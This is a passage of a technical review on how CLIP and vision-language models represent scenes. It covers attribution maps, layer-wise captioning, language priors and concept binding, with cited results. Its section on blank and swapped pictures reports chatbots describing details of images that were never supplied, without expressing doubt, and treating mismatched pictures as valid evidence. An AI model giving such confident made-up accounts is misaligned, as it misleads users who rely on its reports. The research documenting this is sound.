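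They also compared maps for single attributes with object outlines in 50 computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The cosine similarity between map and outline was 0.67 for colours, 0.60 for shapes, 0.58 for materials, 0.46 for sizes and 0.28 for positions such as "left". Adding "left" to "sphere" did not change the map. This ranking is plausible, but the correlation was only 0.04 even for colours, so none of these maps precisely matches the right objects. In the example caption, "beside" would probably contribute very little.

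### Deletion, insertion and overlap

A map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Researchers test this by changing the picture. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring pixels first and track the model's accuracy, which should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they add the same pixels to a blank picture, and accuracy should rise quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, removing or adding 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps and averaging the accuracy over the steps. They measured localisation separately, on photographs with object outlines.

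| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest score inside object | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% | 29% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% | 35% |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 40% | 25% |
| CheferCAM | 0.336 | 0.361 | 47% | 9% |
| Information bottleneck | 0.363 | 0.335 | 26% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% | 13% |
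| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 12% | 0.1% |

CLIPSurgery and MaskCLIP compare processed patch vectors directly with the caption. Grad-CAM is an older gradient method designed for convolutional networks. CLIPSurgery has the best overlap but does clearly worse than Grad-ECLIP on deletion. CLIPSurgery gives nearly the same high score to the whole object, which fills the outline well but doesn't identify the pixels that matter most.

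Bousselham and colleagues' results show an even sharper separation between localisation and faithfulness. On OpenImages, which has thousands of categories, LeGrad's overlap with the labelled objects was 48% for a ViT-B/16 model, compared with 9% for the patch terms. Yet the two were almost equally faithful in deletion tests on ImageNet, with average accuracies of 14.0% and 14.3%.

Overlap with an object's outline can't measure a map's faithfulness because the outline shows where the object is, not which parts of the image the model used. If a model recognises snowboards mainly from the snow, a faithful map for "snowboard" should highlight the snow and will overlap poorly with the board. A program that finds outlines without using CLIP would score perfectly, but its maps wouldn't explain CLIP's output. As Wang and colleagues point out, high scores in irrelevant areas can come from a poor method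 or a flawed model, and overlap alone doesn't show which is the cause.

Overlap also depends on choices that have little to do with CLIP. Bousselham and colleagues report an overlap of 40% for the patch terms on the ImageNet outlines, while Gandelsman and colleagues report 54.5%, even though the two papers give identical figures for most older methods. The difference presumably comes from how each paper turned the scores into a mask. On RefCOCO, where a caption refers to one object among several, Huang and colleagues report overlaps of only 16.3% for their own method, 14.2% for the original information bottleneck, 13.8% for FIxLIP and 13.5% for Grad-ECLIP. The last three are within one standard deviation of each other, and the highest of them is the information bottleneck, which did badly in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

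Deletion and insertion tests use half-erased pictures, which are unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The altered captions in Moeller and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem because both the picture and the sentence remain ordinary. Baniecki and colleagues' results also show that no single test is enough. Moeller and colleagues' method did best at telling four objects apart but poorly on deletion and insertion, probably because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and of token pairs within the picture or within the caption.

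Weight randomisation, a more basic check, replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map barely changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. Wang and colleagues note that Guided Backprop, a well-known gradient method, fails this check. Fine-tuning offers a milder version of this check. After Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION model on COCO captions, the share of highest-scoring patches inside the right box rose from 63% to 83% with the same attribution method. The map therefore responds to the weights, and part of the original inaccuracy must have come from the model.

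### Maps at successive layers

Computing a separate map at each layer may not show where objects take form, because the layers that contribute most vary even between models with the same architecture and loss. Bousselham and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes to the part of the map inside the object in three such ViT-L/14 models. The last layer contributed most in OpenAI's model and in one trained on LAION, while the next-to-last layer contributed most in MetaCLIP, which was trained on differently selected pairs. The middle layers mattered more in the LAION model than in the other two.

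How much the earlier layers help depends on the method and the size of the model. For ViT-B/16, Bousselham and colleagues got the best results on an ImageNet deletion test by combining only a few late layers, but larger models benefited from combining more layers. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-ECLIP was most faithful when it used only the last layer. When the task was to find the COCO photograph that matched a caption, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.033 with one layer, −0.044 with four and −0.183 with eight.

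These results give little evidence about which layers form representations of objects. As with direct effects, a late layer may only pass on what earlier layers computed. Maps from early layers are also at a disadvantage, because they compare image tokens with a caption vector before the network has fully converted the tokens into a form comparable with text.

A map also doesn't show which features CLIP used within the highlighted region. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) gives the example of pictures of different dog breeds, where a map might highlight the entire dog each time without showing whether the snout, the ears or the body shape determined CLIP's choice of breed. Comparing pictures can narrow this down. In Zhao and colleagues' examples for "banana", the map of a photograph follows the yellow colour,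 while the map of a pencil sketch follows the curved outline. CLIP can apparently use either cue, which is some evidence that it associates "banana" with more than yellow, though the evidence comes from only a few pictures.

### Which patches make a sparse feature fire

Attribution can also explain the activation of a single feature inside the network, with no caption involved. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model. A map of where a feature fires can mislead, because attention mixes information from the whole picture and the cause may lie elsewhere. Han and colleagues therefore compute, for feature $k$ and picture $I$, a score for every input patch $q$:

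$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(q,\ A(q \mid z_k, I)) : q \in I\}.$$

ERF stands for effective receptive field, $z_k$ is the feature's activation on the token where it is strongest, and $A$ is any attribution method. AttnLRP was the best of the four methods tested. It passes relevance backwards from the feature to the pixels, with special rules for attention layers.

Labelling a feature from the patches where it is most active can give the wrong label. One feature, named "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor. The attribution scores pointed instead to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" describes it better.

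Han and colleagues checked the scores by inserting patches into a blank picture, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measuring how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster when patches were ranked by attribution than by activation. Attribution did slightly better even for features that fire on the object they represent.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those that activate somewhere other than where the image shows the evidence for them. Such features were rare before layer 9, and all of those activated only on the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where they included features for "knight in armour" and "three". Because the researchers inspected only 100 features per layer, the true share at the peak could plausibly be from 8 to 22%. They also acknowledge that the sorting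 is subjective.

The increase is consistent with late layers combining evidence from across the image, but it doesn't show at which layer object features first appear, because a feature that activates only when the whole dog is visible and one that activates on fur alone can both count as local. An insertion test at every layer would show this more directly, by measuring how much of an object has to be visible before its feature activates.

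## Turning the features of a layer into sentences

Attribution maps show which parts of an image support a caption, but someone has to supply the caption. Attaching a text generator to the encoder and reading its output tests more directly whether CLIP's features amount to a scene description. However, it is hard to determine how much of the text comes from the features and how much from the generator.

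### Captions from single layers

Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, trained a network to translate vectors from any layer of an image encoder into input for a language model. In their method, DeViL, the image encoder and the language model (the small OPT-125M) are both frozen. Between them is a translator, a 12-layer transformer that turns a layer's vectors, averaged over the picture, into ten new vectors $\hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_{10}$. The language model treats these as the beginning of a text and continues it. If the picture's real caption is $t_1, t_2, \dots$, training adjusts the translator to maximise

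$$\sum_k \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(t_k \mid \hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_{10}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

over about three million captioned pictures from the web.

The translator has to work on one layer at a time, and even on one location within a layer, although the captions describe whole pictures. Dani and colleagues therefore left out random layers and locations during training. Captions from CLIP's last layer alone then scored 75.9 on CIDEr, compared with 4.7 without the random omissions. CIDEr measures how closely a text's phrases match those in human captions, with rarer phrases counting more.

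For one location in a picture of a school bus, the text from a CLIP transformer contained "square" at layer 3, "yellow" at layer 6 and "bus" at layer 12, the last. This fits the common account very neatly, but it is a single example that the researchers selected. They also generated one caption per layer for a whole collection of pictures:

| CLIP layer | CIDEr | Different words used | Adjectives | Verbs |
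|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.2 | 2,554 | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 44.1 | 4,115 | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 61.6 | 4,790 | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Dani and colleagues see a shift from simple attributes to richer descriptions that include relations and actions. The CIDEr score triples, which is good evidence that later layers are easier to turn into captions, but the shift from adjectives to verbs is only one or two percentage points. The growth in vocabulary has another possible explanation. When a layer's vectors give the translator little usable information, the training objective favours common captions, which use few different words. The text from layer 3 may therefore be simple because the generator defaults to common captions, not because the layer represents simple things.

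The translator is also far more powerful than a linear probe. It has 88 million trained weights, about as many as the encoder, so some of the abstraction in the captions could come from the translator rather than the encoder.

### Which encoder layer a chatbot uses

Chatbots that accept images work in a similar way, but they usually keep one vector per patch instead of an average. In LLaVA, a widely copied open design, CLIP divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches. A small network called the projector then converts each patch token $h$ from one chosen layer into a vector of the length that the language model uses for words. A typical projector computes

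$$g(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The language model receives the 576 vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer. Since the projector handles each token separately, only the encoder and the language model can combine information from different patches.

LLaVA takes its tokens from the next-to-last layer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that choice by training a separate small LLaVA-style model on each of CLIP's 24 layers. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, from *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, an earlier version of their paper *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower*.

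| CLIP layer | Reading text in photos | General questions | Spatial questions and counting | Whether an object is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 72.3 |
| 12 | 16.6 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 80.6 |
| 18 | 31.4 | 54.4 | 47.3 | 84.3 |
| 23 | 33.7 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 84.0 |
| 24 | 30.6 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 83.7 |

Layer 23 was best for reading text, but layer 18 scored 3 points higher on spatial questions. That lead shrank to 0.8 points when Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set from 665,000 examples to 737,000, and to 0.6 points when they enlarged it to a million. Some of the added examples were about counting and spatial relations. The researchers conclude that layer 23 still contains the fine detail, but that the model needs more training to extract it.

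Small differences between layers in this study are weak evidence, because the training runs seem to vary a lot. On reading text, layer 19 scored 18.3%, while the layers on either side scored 31.4% and 32.1%. Each layer only adds to a running sum, so the encoder is unlikely to lose this content at layer 19 and recover it at layer 20.

Combining layers 3, 18 and 23 raised accuracy on reading text to 37.7%. On spatial questions, the combination reached 44.6%, barely better than layer 23 alone and worse than layer 18 alone.

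In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed tokens from other layers into the projectors of two trained video chatbots, without retraining them. In 13 of 14 combinations of chatbot and benchmark, the best layer beat the usual next-to-last layer, but only by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results would produce some gain by chance. The test also favours layers close to the usual one, because each projector was trained on tokens from that layer.

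The best layer depended on the encoder. With a 27-layer SigLIP encoder, the last layer was best on five of seven benchmarks. With a 24-layer CLIP encoder, the best layer was always between layers 20 and 23, never the last. This is probably because SigLIP, unlike CLIP, uses the last layer's patch tokens to form its output.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a way to find good layers without running the benchmarks. They averaged the patch tokens of each of 100 pictures, rescaled the results, and measured how evenly these vectors spread over different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the share of the total spread that falls along direction $j$, the measure is the entropy

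$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_j \lambda_j \log \lambda_j,$$

divided by its largest possible value. The best layer was among the three with the highest entropy on all seven benchmarks for SigLIP, but on only two of seven for CLIP. Even the SigLIP result is less impressive than it looks, since always choosing the last three layers would have succeeded on six of the seven.

### Captions and reading text

Perception Encoder gives the clearest contrast between kinds of description. Bolya and colleagues attached a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters to three layers of the 50-layer encoder, then trained the projector and the encoder together. They averaged the results over several benchmarks of each kind. The caption scores are CIDEr, and the others are mostly accuracies in percent.

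| Output layer | Captions | Reading text in charts and documents | Questions about photos | Questions about videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 112.8 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 115.7 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 54.1 |
| 50 | 116.7 | 56.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 |

The last layer gave the best captions, but by only one point. It scored 9.3 points lower than layer 47 on reading text. Layer 47 had also been best for answering questions about images when the encoder was frozen, so the choice of layer matters even when training can adapt the encoder.

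Captions rarely depend on small details, but a question about a chart may depend on one small number in a corner. Captions can therefore get slightly better in the last layers even as much of the fine detail stops being accessible there, so a good caption score is weak evidence that a layer supports a full scene description.

Reading text still depends on fairly late layers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on those questions was at most 11% for every CLIP layer before the twelfth. This makes sense because the encoder has to combine strokes into letters and letters into words before a language model can easily use them.

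### The language-prior objection

The main objection to all this evidence is that the generator may supply the description itself. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A language model learns from text what scenes usually contain. Kitchens have sinks, for example, and school buses are yellow.
2. Training on captions or answers rewards likely words, whether the picture or the rest of the text makes them likely.
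3. The usual scores compare the output with what people wrote, and a likely guess is often right.
4. A fluent and accurate description can therefore include details that the encoder's features don't contain.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show how little training may penalise a model for ignoring the picture. Let $V$ be the picture, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer, and let the entropy $H$ measure uncertainty. Compared with the best model that uses the picture, the best model that ignores it has a higher loss by exactly

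$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which is the information that the picture adds once the question is known.

Suppose a dataset contains questions about the colour of a school bus. The answer is "yellow" 90% of the time and "white" 10% of the time, and the picture always shows which is correct. A model that ignores the picture can be right 90% of the time by always answering "yellow". Its lowest possible loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 if the two colours were equally common. The easier the answer is to predict without the picture, the less training pushes the model to use the picture.

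The first three steps seem clearly right, but the conclusion only applies to details that one could guess from the question or from other parts of the scene. The objection is also weaker against comparisons between layers. DeViL uses the same translator and language model for every layer, so the change from "square" to "yellow" to "bus" must come from the features. The objection matters more when someone reads the text from a single layer as a list of what that layer contains. If the text mentions a yellow school bus, the features may only have specified a school bus.

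### Blank and swapped pictures

The simplest control is to remove the picture. In an early example, *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues trained an image encoder to produce input for a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. They also trained a blind version the same way, but with every picture blacked out. After training only on captions, the normal system answered 29.5% of questions about photographs correctly, and the blind one 26.2%. When the training included questions from the same benchmark, the scores were 48.4% and 39.1%. Their encoder was a convolutional network trained from scratch, so these figures don't measure what CLIP contributes, but they show how much a system can get right without the picture.

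Larger models can do even more without pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without attaching them. On average, the models described visual details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images, though lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions account for part of that. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. Without access to any X-rays, it beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10% on average.

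The wording of the prompt also affects this baseline. Asadi and colleagues found that a model's accuracy dropped when they told it that the image was missing and that it should guess. Measuring the blind baseline that way would underestimate how well the language model can answer without the image.

Swapping pictures is a stricter test than removing them, because a model might notice a blank image but accept a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues express a model's dependence on the picture as

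$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid Q, V)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, V')\bigr)\right],$$

where $V'$ is another picture that could have come with the same question, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions over answers are. $G$ is zero only if changing the picture never changes the answer.

The experiments paired each question with four pictures: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and a wrong one of a different kind. Across ten open models, 45 to 88% of answers to the three invalid inputs treated the missing evidence as present. Training the models to decline questions with invalid pictures reduced this share to between 3 and 18%, and the remaining failures were mostly on wrong pictures of the right kind. The training also made one model decline 3.5 to 25% of valid questions, depending on the random seed.

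The training changed the projector and parts of the language model, but not the image encoder. The encoder's features must therefore already have contained enough information to recognise most of the mismatched pictures, even though the original models answered as if there were no mismatch.

### Frozen generators and simple projectors

Another way to limit the generator's contribution is to freeze it, so that it can't learn patterns specific to one set of captions or questions. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) freezes both the encoder and the language model, trains only a small projector, and compares encoders using each of two language models. If the encoders rank in the same order with both, the ranking is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one language model.

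A frozen language model still has its language prior. Both language models have learned that school buses are yellow, for example. The trained part in front of them can also learn to steer them towards common answers, whatever the picture shows. That is how the blind system of Tsimpoukelli and colleagues reached 39.1% with a frozen language model. A control with blank pictures is therefore still needed when the generator is frozen.

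Bolya and colleagues also compared frozen and trained language models as generators, using layer 47 of Perception Encoder. Training the language model as well raised the caption score from 115.7 to 117.6, but the text-reading score barely changed, from 65.9 to 65.8. One would expect this if the extra training mainly taught the language model how captions are usually written.

A simpler projector can do less computation. When Bolya and colleagues replaced their two-layer projector with a linear one, the caption score fell only to 114.1 and the text-reading score to 64.5. So a language model can use most of this content after a linear map of each token, although the encoder in this experiment could adapt to the projector. Linear maps can also connect a language model to encoders trained without captions, so their success doesn't show that the encoder learned its content from language.

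A language model can also do some of the visual analysis itself instead of guessing. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in three chatbots built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's features contain meaningful content that the language model can use directly, but that the language model can also make up for weaker features. If a chatbot correctly describes how two objects are arranged, the encoder may have represented the relation, or the language model may have worked it out from separate patches. Replacing the picture with a blank one can't distinguish these cases, because both depend on the image.

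### When the output ignores the features

The opposite error is to conclude from a wrong or incomplete description that the encoder missed something. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this by blurring the part of a picture that a question asks about. If $f$ gives a chatbot's probabilities for the next word, $x$ is the picture, $\tilde{x}$ the blurred version and $q$ the question, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

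$$\mathrm{VSI} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, q)\bigr).$$

Across six chatbots and three benchmarks, the index was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of the questions. Zhang then selected 83 pictures for which one of the chatbots, Qwen3-VL, scored below 0.05. Linear probes on each chatbot's own image encoder distinguished blurred versions from the originals with 72 to 79% accuracy, but blurring changed the chatbots' most likely next word for only 2 to 11% of the pictures. On pictures with high scores, the probes reached 86 to 91% accuracy, and the answers changed much more often.

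The result shows that information can leave the encoder without affecting the answer, but three details of the method make the gap look larger than it is:

- The probe detects blur, which is a low-level property. An encoder could register that a region is blurred without representing the object that the question asks about.
- Guessing gives the probe 50% accuracy, whereas an answer that never changes gives 0%. Subtracting one figure from the other, as Zhang does, therefore overstates the difference.
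- The threshold allows fairly large changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 78% and "no" gets the rest, the index is only 0.05.

An unchanged answer can also be reasonable, since a blurred spoon next to a bowl of soup is still probably a spoon.

Studies that probe for the answer itself avoid the first problem. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on six visual tasks, including finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. The chatbots often did no better than chance, although their encoders' features were good enough to solve the tasks. Fu and colleagues checked whether the visual information degrades on its way through the language model. Readouts at every layer did about as well as the encoder, so the information was still there. The chatbots' choices among the options also resembled those they made without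 a picture.

*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found a similar gap for surface slant, a property that depends on texture. Linear probes could recover the slant from the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but the chatbot failed at the task until the researchers trained it on pictures of slanted surfaces. At the encoder's input, before any of its 32 layers, a probe for one measure of slant had an $R^2$ of only 0.03, so the encoder had made slant much easier for a probe to recover.

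Probes inside the language model need extra care because they may pick up an answer that the model inferred from the question rather than the picture. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that such probes can overstate how much a model relies on the picture, unless the experimenter also tests them with the picture removed.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) largely avoids this problem by using altered pictures, such as an animal with an extra leg, so that the question alone would point to the wrong number. The study trained a small nonlinear probe at each layer of the language model to read out the count, then examined the cases where two Qwen chatbots gave the familiar number instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger one, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half, before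 the familiar number took over in later layers. In those cases the encoder had supplied the information the language model needed for the right answer, but the language prior displaced it.

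## Whether the embedding says which properties belong to which object

A chatbot's language model can supply part of a description, so testing the third premise requires looking at the image embedding itself. Swapping the colours of a red square and a blue circle changes the correct description of the scene but not a list of the colours and shapes in it.

### Concepts, objects and binding

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, define what a model must do to pass such a test. Colour and shape are concepts, "red" and "square" are values of those concepts, and an object is a combination of values, such as a red square. Let $s(x, y)$ be the similarity of picture $x$ and caption $y$. A model has concept recognition if every value in the scene scores higher than every absent value of the same concept:

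$$\min_{v\ \text{present}} s(x, y_v) > \max_{v'\ \text{absent}} s(x, y_{v'}).$$

It has object recognition if every whole object in the picture scores higher than every absent one. For the picture above, "red square" and "blue circle" must both score higher than "blue square", "red circle" and every other absent combination. Binding means having both abilities. Uselis and colleagues call binding cross-modal if the ordinary similarities between images and captions pass these tests, and uni-modal if passing them takes a probe trained on image embeddings alone or caption embeddings alone.

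A small calculation shows how a model can recognize concepts without binding them to objects. Suppose an encoder represents each object as the sum of its property vectors, and each scene as the sum of its object vectors. Let red be (1, 0, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0, 0), square (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle (0, 0, 0, 1).

| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
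| blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The two scenes get the same embedding whatever the four vectors are, because both sums have the same four terms. Concept recognition works, because each of the four properties has a dot product of 1 with the sum, while a fifth direction for "green" would have 0. But object recognition fails, because "red square" and "blue square" both score 2.

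The two scenes can be told apart if each object gets a fifth number, the product of its colour and its shape, where red and square count as +1 and blue and circle as −1. The red square and the blue circle each get +1, which adds up to 2. The blue square and the red circle each get −1, which adds up to −2. The fifth number separates the scenes only because it depends on colour and shape jointly.

### The evidence for a list of contents

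*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that CLIP represents only what an image contains, not which properties belong to which object. A bag of words is a text reduced to its words, without their order. The usual test gives the model an image and two captions, one correct and one with the objects' properties swapped, and checks which caption scores higher.

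Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, repeated this test on computer-generated scenes with two objects, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time for CLEVR, a standard set of scenes with simple solids, and 51% and 50% of the time for two sets of animal pictures.

These failures come from matching properties to objects, not from poor recognition of colours or objects. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), the best models did well on pictures of a single object, where the wrong captions changed either the object or its colour. Their accuracy collapsed only when a picture had several objects whose properties they had to keep apart. Zhao and colleagues' attribution maps fit this, since the map for an adjective and noun together was nearly the sum of the two separate maps.

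Lewis, Nayak and colleagues also found poor binding in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024). However, Koishigarina and colleagues point out that the two-object test in that paper also requires a model to generalise to new combinations, so a model could fail because it binds poorly or because it generalises poorly.

### What the training loss pays for binding

CLIP's training does little to encourage binding. If an image's caption is "a red car and a blue dog", detecting a car and a dog is enough to rule out nearly every other caption in the batch. Encoding which of them is red helps only if the batch also contains something like "a blue car and a red dog".

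Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, turns this argument into a theorem. A dual encoder is a pair of encoders, like CLIP's, whose outputs meet only in a single similarity score. Take any scoring rule $S$, and let $\bar{S}$ be the same rule with its scores averaged over all captions that use the same words, so that it can't bind. If training compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time, the losses satisfy

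$$L(\bar{S}) - L(S) \le (\pi + \pi_{\mathrm{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the rate at which someone deliberately supplies a swapped caption as the wrong one, and $\pi_{\mathrm{impl}}$ is the chance that a random wrong caption uses the same words as the right one. $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which $S$ scores the right caption above captions with different words, and $R$ is how much $S$'s scores vary among captions with the same words. If $\Delta$ is large, the last term is negligible.

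If one wrong caption in a million uses the same words as the right one, binding lowers the loss by at most 0.0000007, plus the last term. CLIP's training task is harder because it compares each picture with 32,767 wrong captions at once. At the same rate, about 3% of pictures would be compared with a wrong caption that uses the same words, so binding would lower the loss more, but still only for a small share of pictures.

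Lo also shows that a model with exactly reversed binding, which always scores the swapped caption higher, has a loss that is higher by only about $\pi$ times the average binding margin. With almost no swapped captions in the data, training barely distinguishes correct binding from reversed binding. But training doesn't work against binding, since the best possible scoring rule with unlimited capacity binds.

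### Binding within images and within text

The caption test can fail even if both embeddings contain the right information. To check whether they do, Koishigarina and colleagues trained two linear probes for each object, such as "cube". One predicted the object's colour from the image embedding and the other from the caption embedding. Accuracy on test scenes was 95 to 99% for images and 99 to 100% for captions. They conclude that CLIP encodes binding in both embeddings and fails only to match the two.

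The 12% chance level given for CLEVR, which has eight colours, makes the result look more impressive than it is. If an embedding encoded only that a scene contained red and blue, and not which object was which, a probe could still get the cube's colour right about half the time. A better control is a set of encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to recognise every property without attaching any to an object. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's 96% for images on CLEVR is well above the control's 66%, but the control also shows that an encoder can encode some information about which properties belong to which object even when its training doesn't require it.

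Probes can also recover which properties belong to which object from an untrained encoder. Uselis and colleagues tested this on PUG:SPARE, a set of photorealistic generated pictures, each with two coloured animals. Their test was strict: a linear probe had to score both animals in the picture above every combination of colour and animal that was absent. It succeeded for 88% of scenes with CLIP's image embedding and for 71% with that of an untrained copy. Much of the binding that probes find in two-object scenes is therefore information from the input that random layers also preserve.

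In another experiment, Koishigarina and colleagues generated pictures of many green spheres and red cubes, half of which also contained one red sphere. A linear probe on CLIP's image embedding detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while an untrained CLIP and zero-shot classification performed at chance.

They argue that a bag of words couldn't do this, because the red sphere adds no new property. That is true of a list that records only whether each property is present, but a sum of concept vectors also depends on how many times each property occurs. The scene has equal numbers of red things and cubes until the red sphere is added, which leaves one more red thing than cubes. A linear probe could detect that difference without any binding.

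The most convincing part of the paper is LABCLIP, a method meant to correct how CLIP matches images to captions. It leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies each caption embedding $y$ by a learned matrix $A$, so the score becomes $x \cdot (Ay)$. Koishigarina and colleagues trained $A$ with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on the caption test rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. No matrix could do this if the original and swapped scenes had the same image embedding, or if the two captions had the same text embedding.

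The probes' weights also show the mismatch. The directions for reading colours from image embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20 with the corresponding directions for captions before the correction, and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

### Scenes as sums of object vectors

To see how binding is stored, Uselis and colleagues gave each object a vector $u_o$, the average embedding of all scenes that contain it. They then tested whether a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors,

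$$f(x) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2}.$$

Unlike the sum in the toy example, this sum can encode which properties belong to which object, because "red square" has its own vector, which needn't equal "red" plus "square".

On PUG:SPARE, the sums explained 75% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, and 84% when each object had separate vectors for the first and second position. For an untrained copy, the figures were 47% and 53%, so training makes a clear difference here. This doesn't require captions, since DINOv2, which is trained without them, reached 78% and 86%.

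Sums of concept vectors did worse than sums of object vectors. They explained 30% of the variance, or 71% when each concept had a separate vector for each position. Uselis and colleagues take the 71% to mean that most of the embedding is a bag of concepts. But a model with separate vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right" is no longer a plain bag of concepts, because "red on the left" and "square on the left" together imply a red square.

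If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's should give the embedding of the edited scene. Uselis and colleagues tested whether the edited vector was closest to the embedding of the intended scene. For a CLIP model smaller than ViT-L/14, this worked every time on CLEVR when the scene's two objects had nothing in common, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or a shape, as a red cube and a red sphere do. For ViT-L/14, it worked 10% of the time when the objects shared a colour or a shape. This is probably because the vectors of similar objects overlap, so removing one object also removes part of the other.

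Most of these scenes are simple renderings. For a more realistic test, Uselis and colleagues had an image generator make 625 pictures of pairs such as a striped mug and a floral backpack. The sum of two object vectors was closest to the right scene in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% expected by chance and 93% on PUG:SPARE.

### Why CLIP's object vectors don't generalise

An image encoder and a text encoder are more likely to agree on a new combination, such as a purple giraffe, if both use the same simple rule to build an object's vector from its properties. Uselis and colleagues looked for such a rule by training small neural networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects' properties. They then tested these networks on scenes containing only objects absent from the networks' training data.

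Linear probes on the predicted image embeddings identified the right concepts with up to 97% accuracy but the right objects with at most 17%. For CLIP's text encoder, the figures were 100% and 21%. Two other kinds of predictor did no better. CLIP's vector for "purple giraffe" therefore seems to depend on that particular combination in a way that can't be predicted from the vectors of other purple things and other giraffes. If each encoder has its own irregular mapping, one would expect the encoders to differ on which properties go together.

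Dual encoders can learn a regular mapping. Uselis and colleagues used a contrastive loss to train small ones from scratch on artificial scenes with up to 125,000 possible objects. The models recognised unseen objects at below-chance rates when training covered 30% of the possible objects, but almost perfectly when it covered 40%. The models generalised best when their embeddings fit a formula with products of concept vectors, like the fifth number in the toy example. The same formula, applied to CLIP and DINOv2, recovered concepts but almost no objects.

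The paper emphasises how many combinations the models saw, but their training also rewarded binding more than CLIP's did, because the wrong answers regularly included objects made by swapping properties within a scene. The experiment shows that a dual encoder can learn to bind, but not that more web data would be enough for CLIP.

### Binding information in bits

Probe accuracy depends on how hard the test is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Let $O$ be a list that records, for every possible object, whether it is in the scene, and let $Z$ be the vector under study. The binding information in $Z$ is the mutual information between the two,

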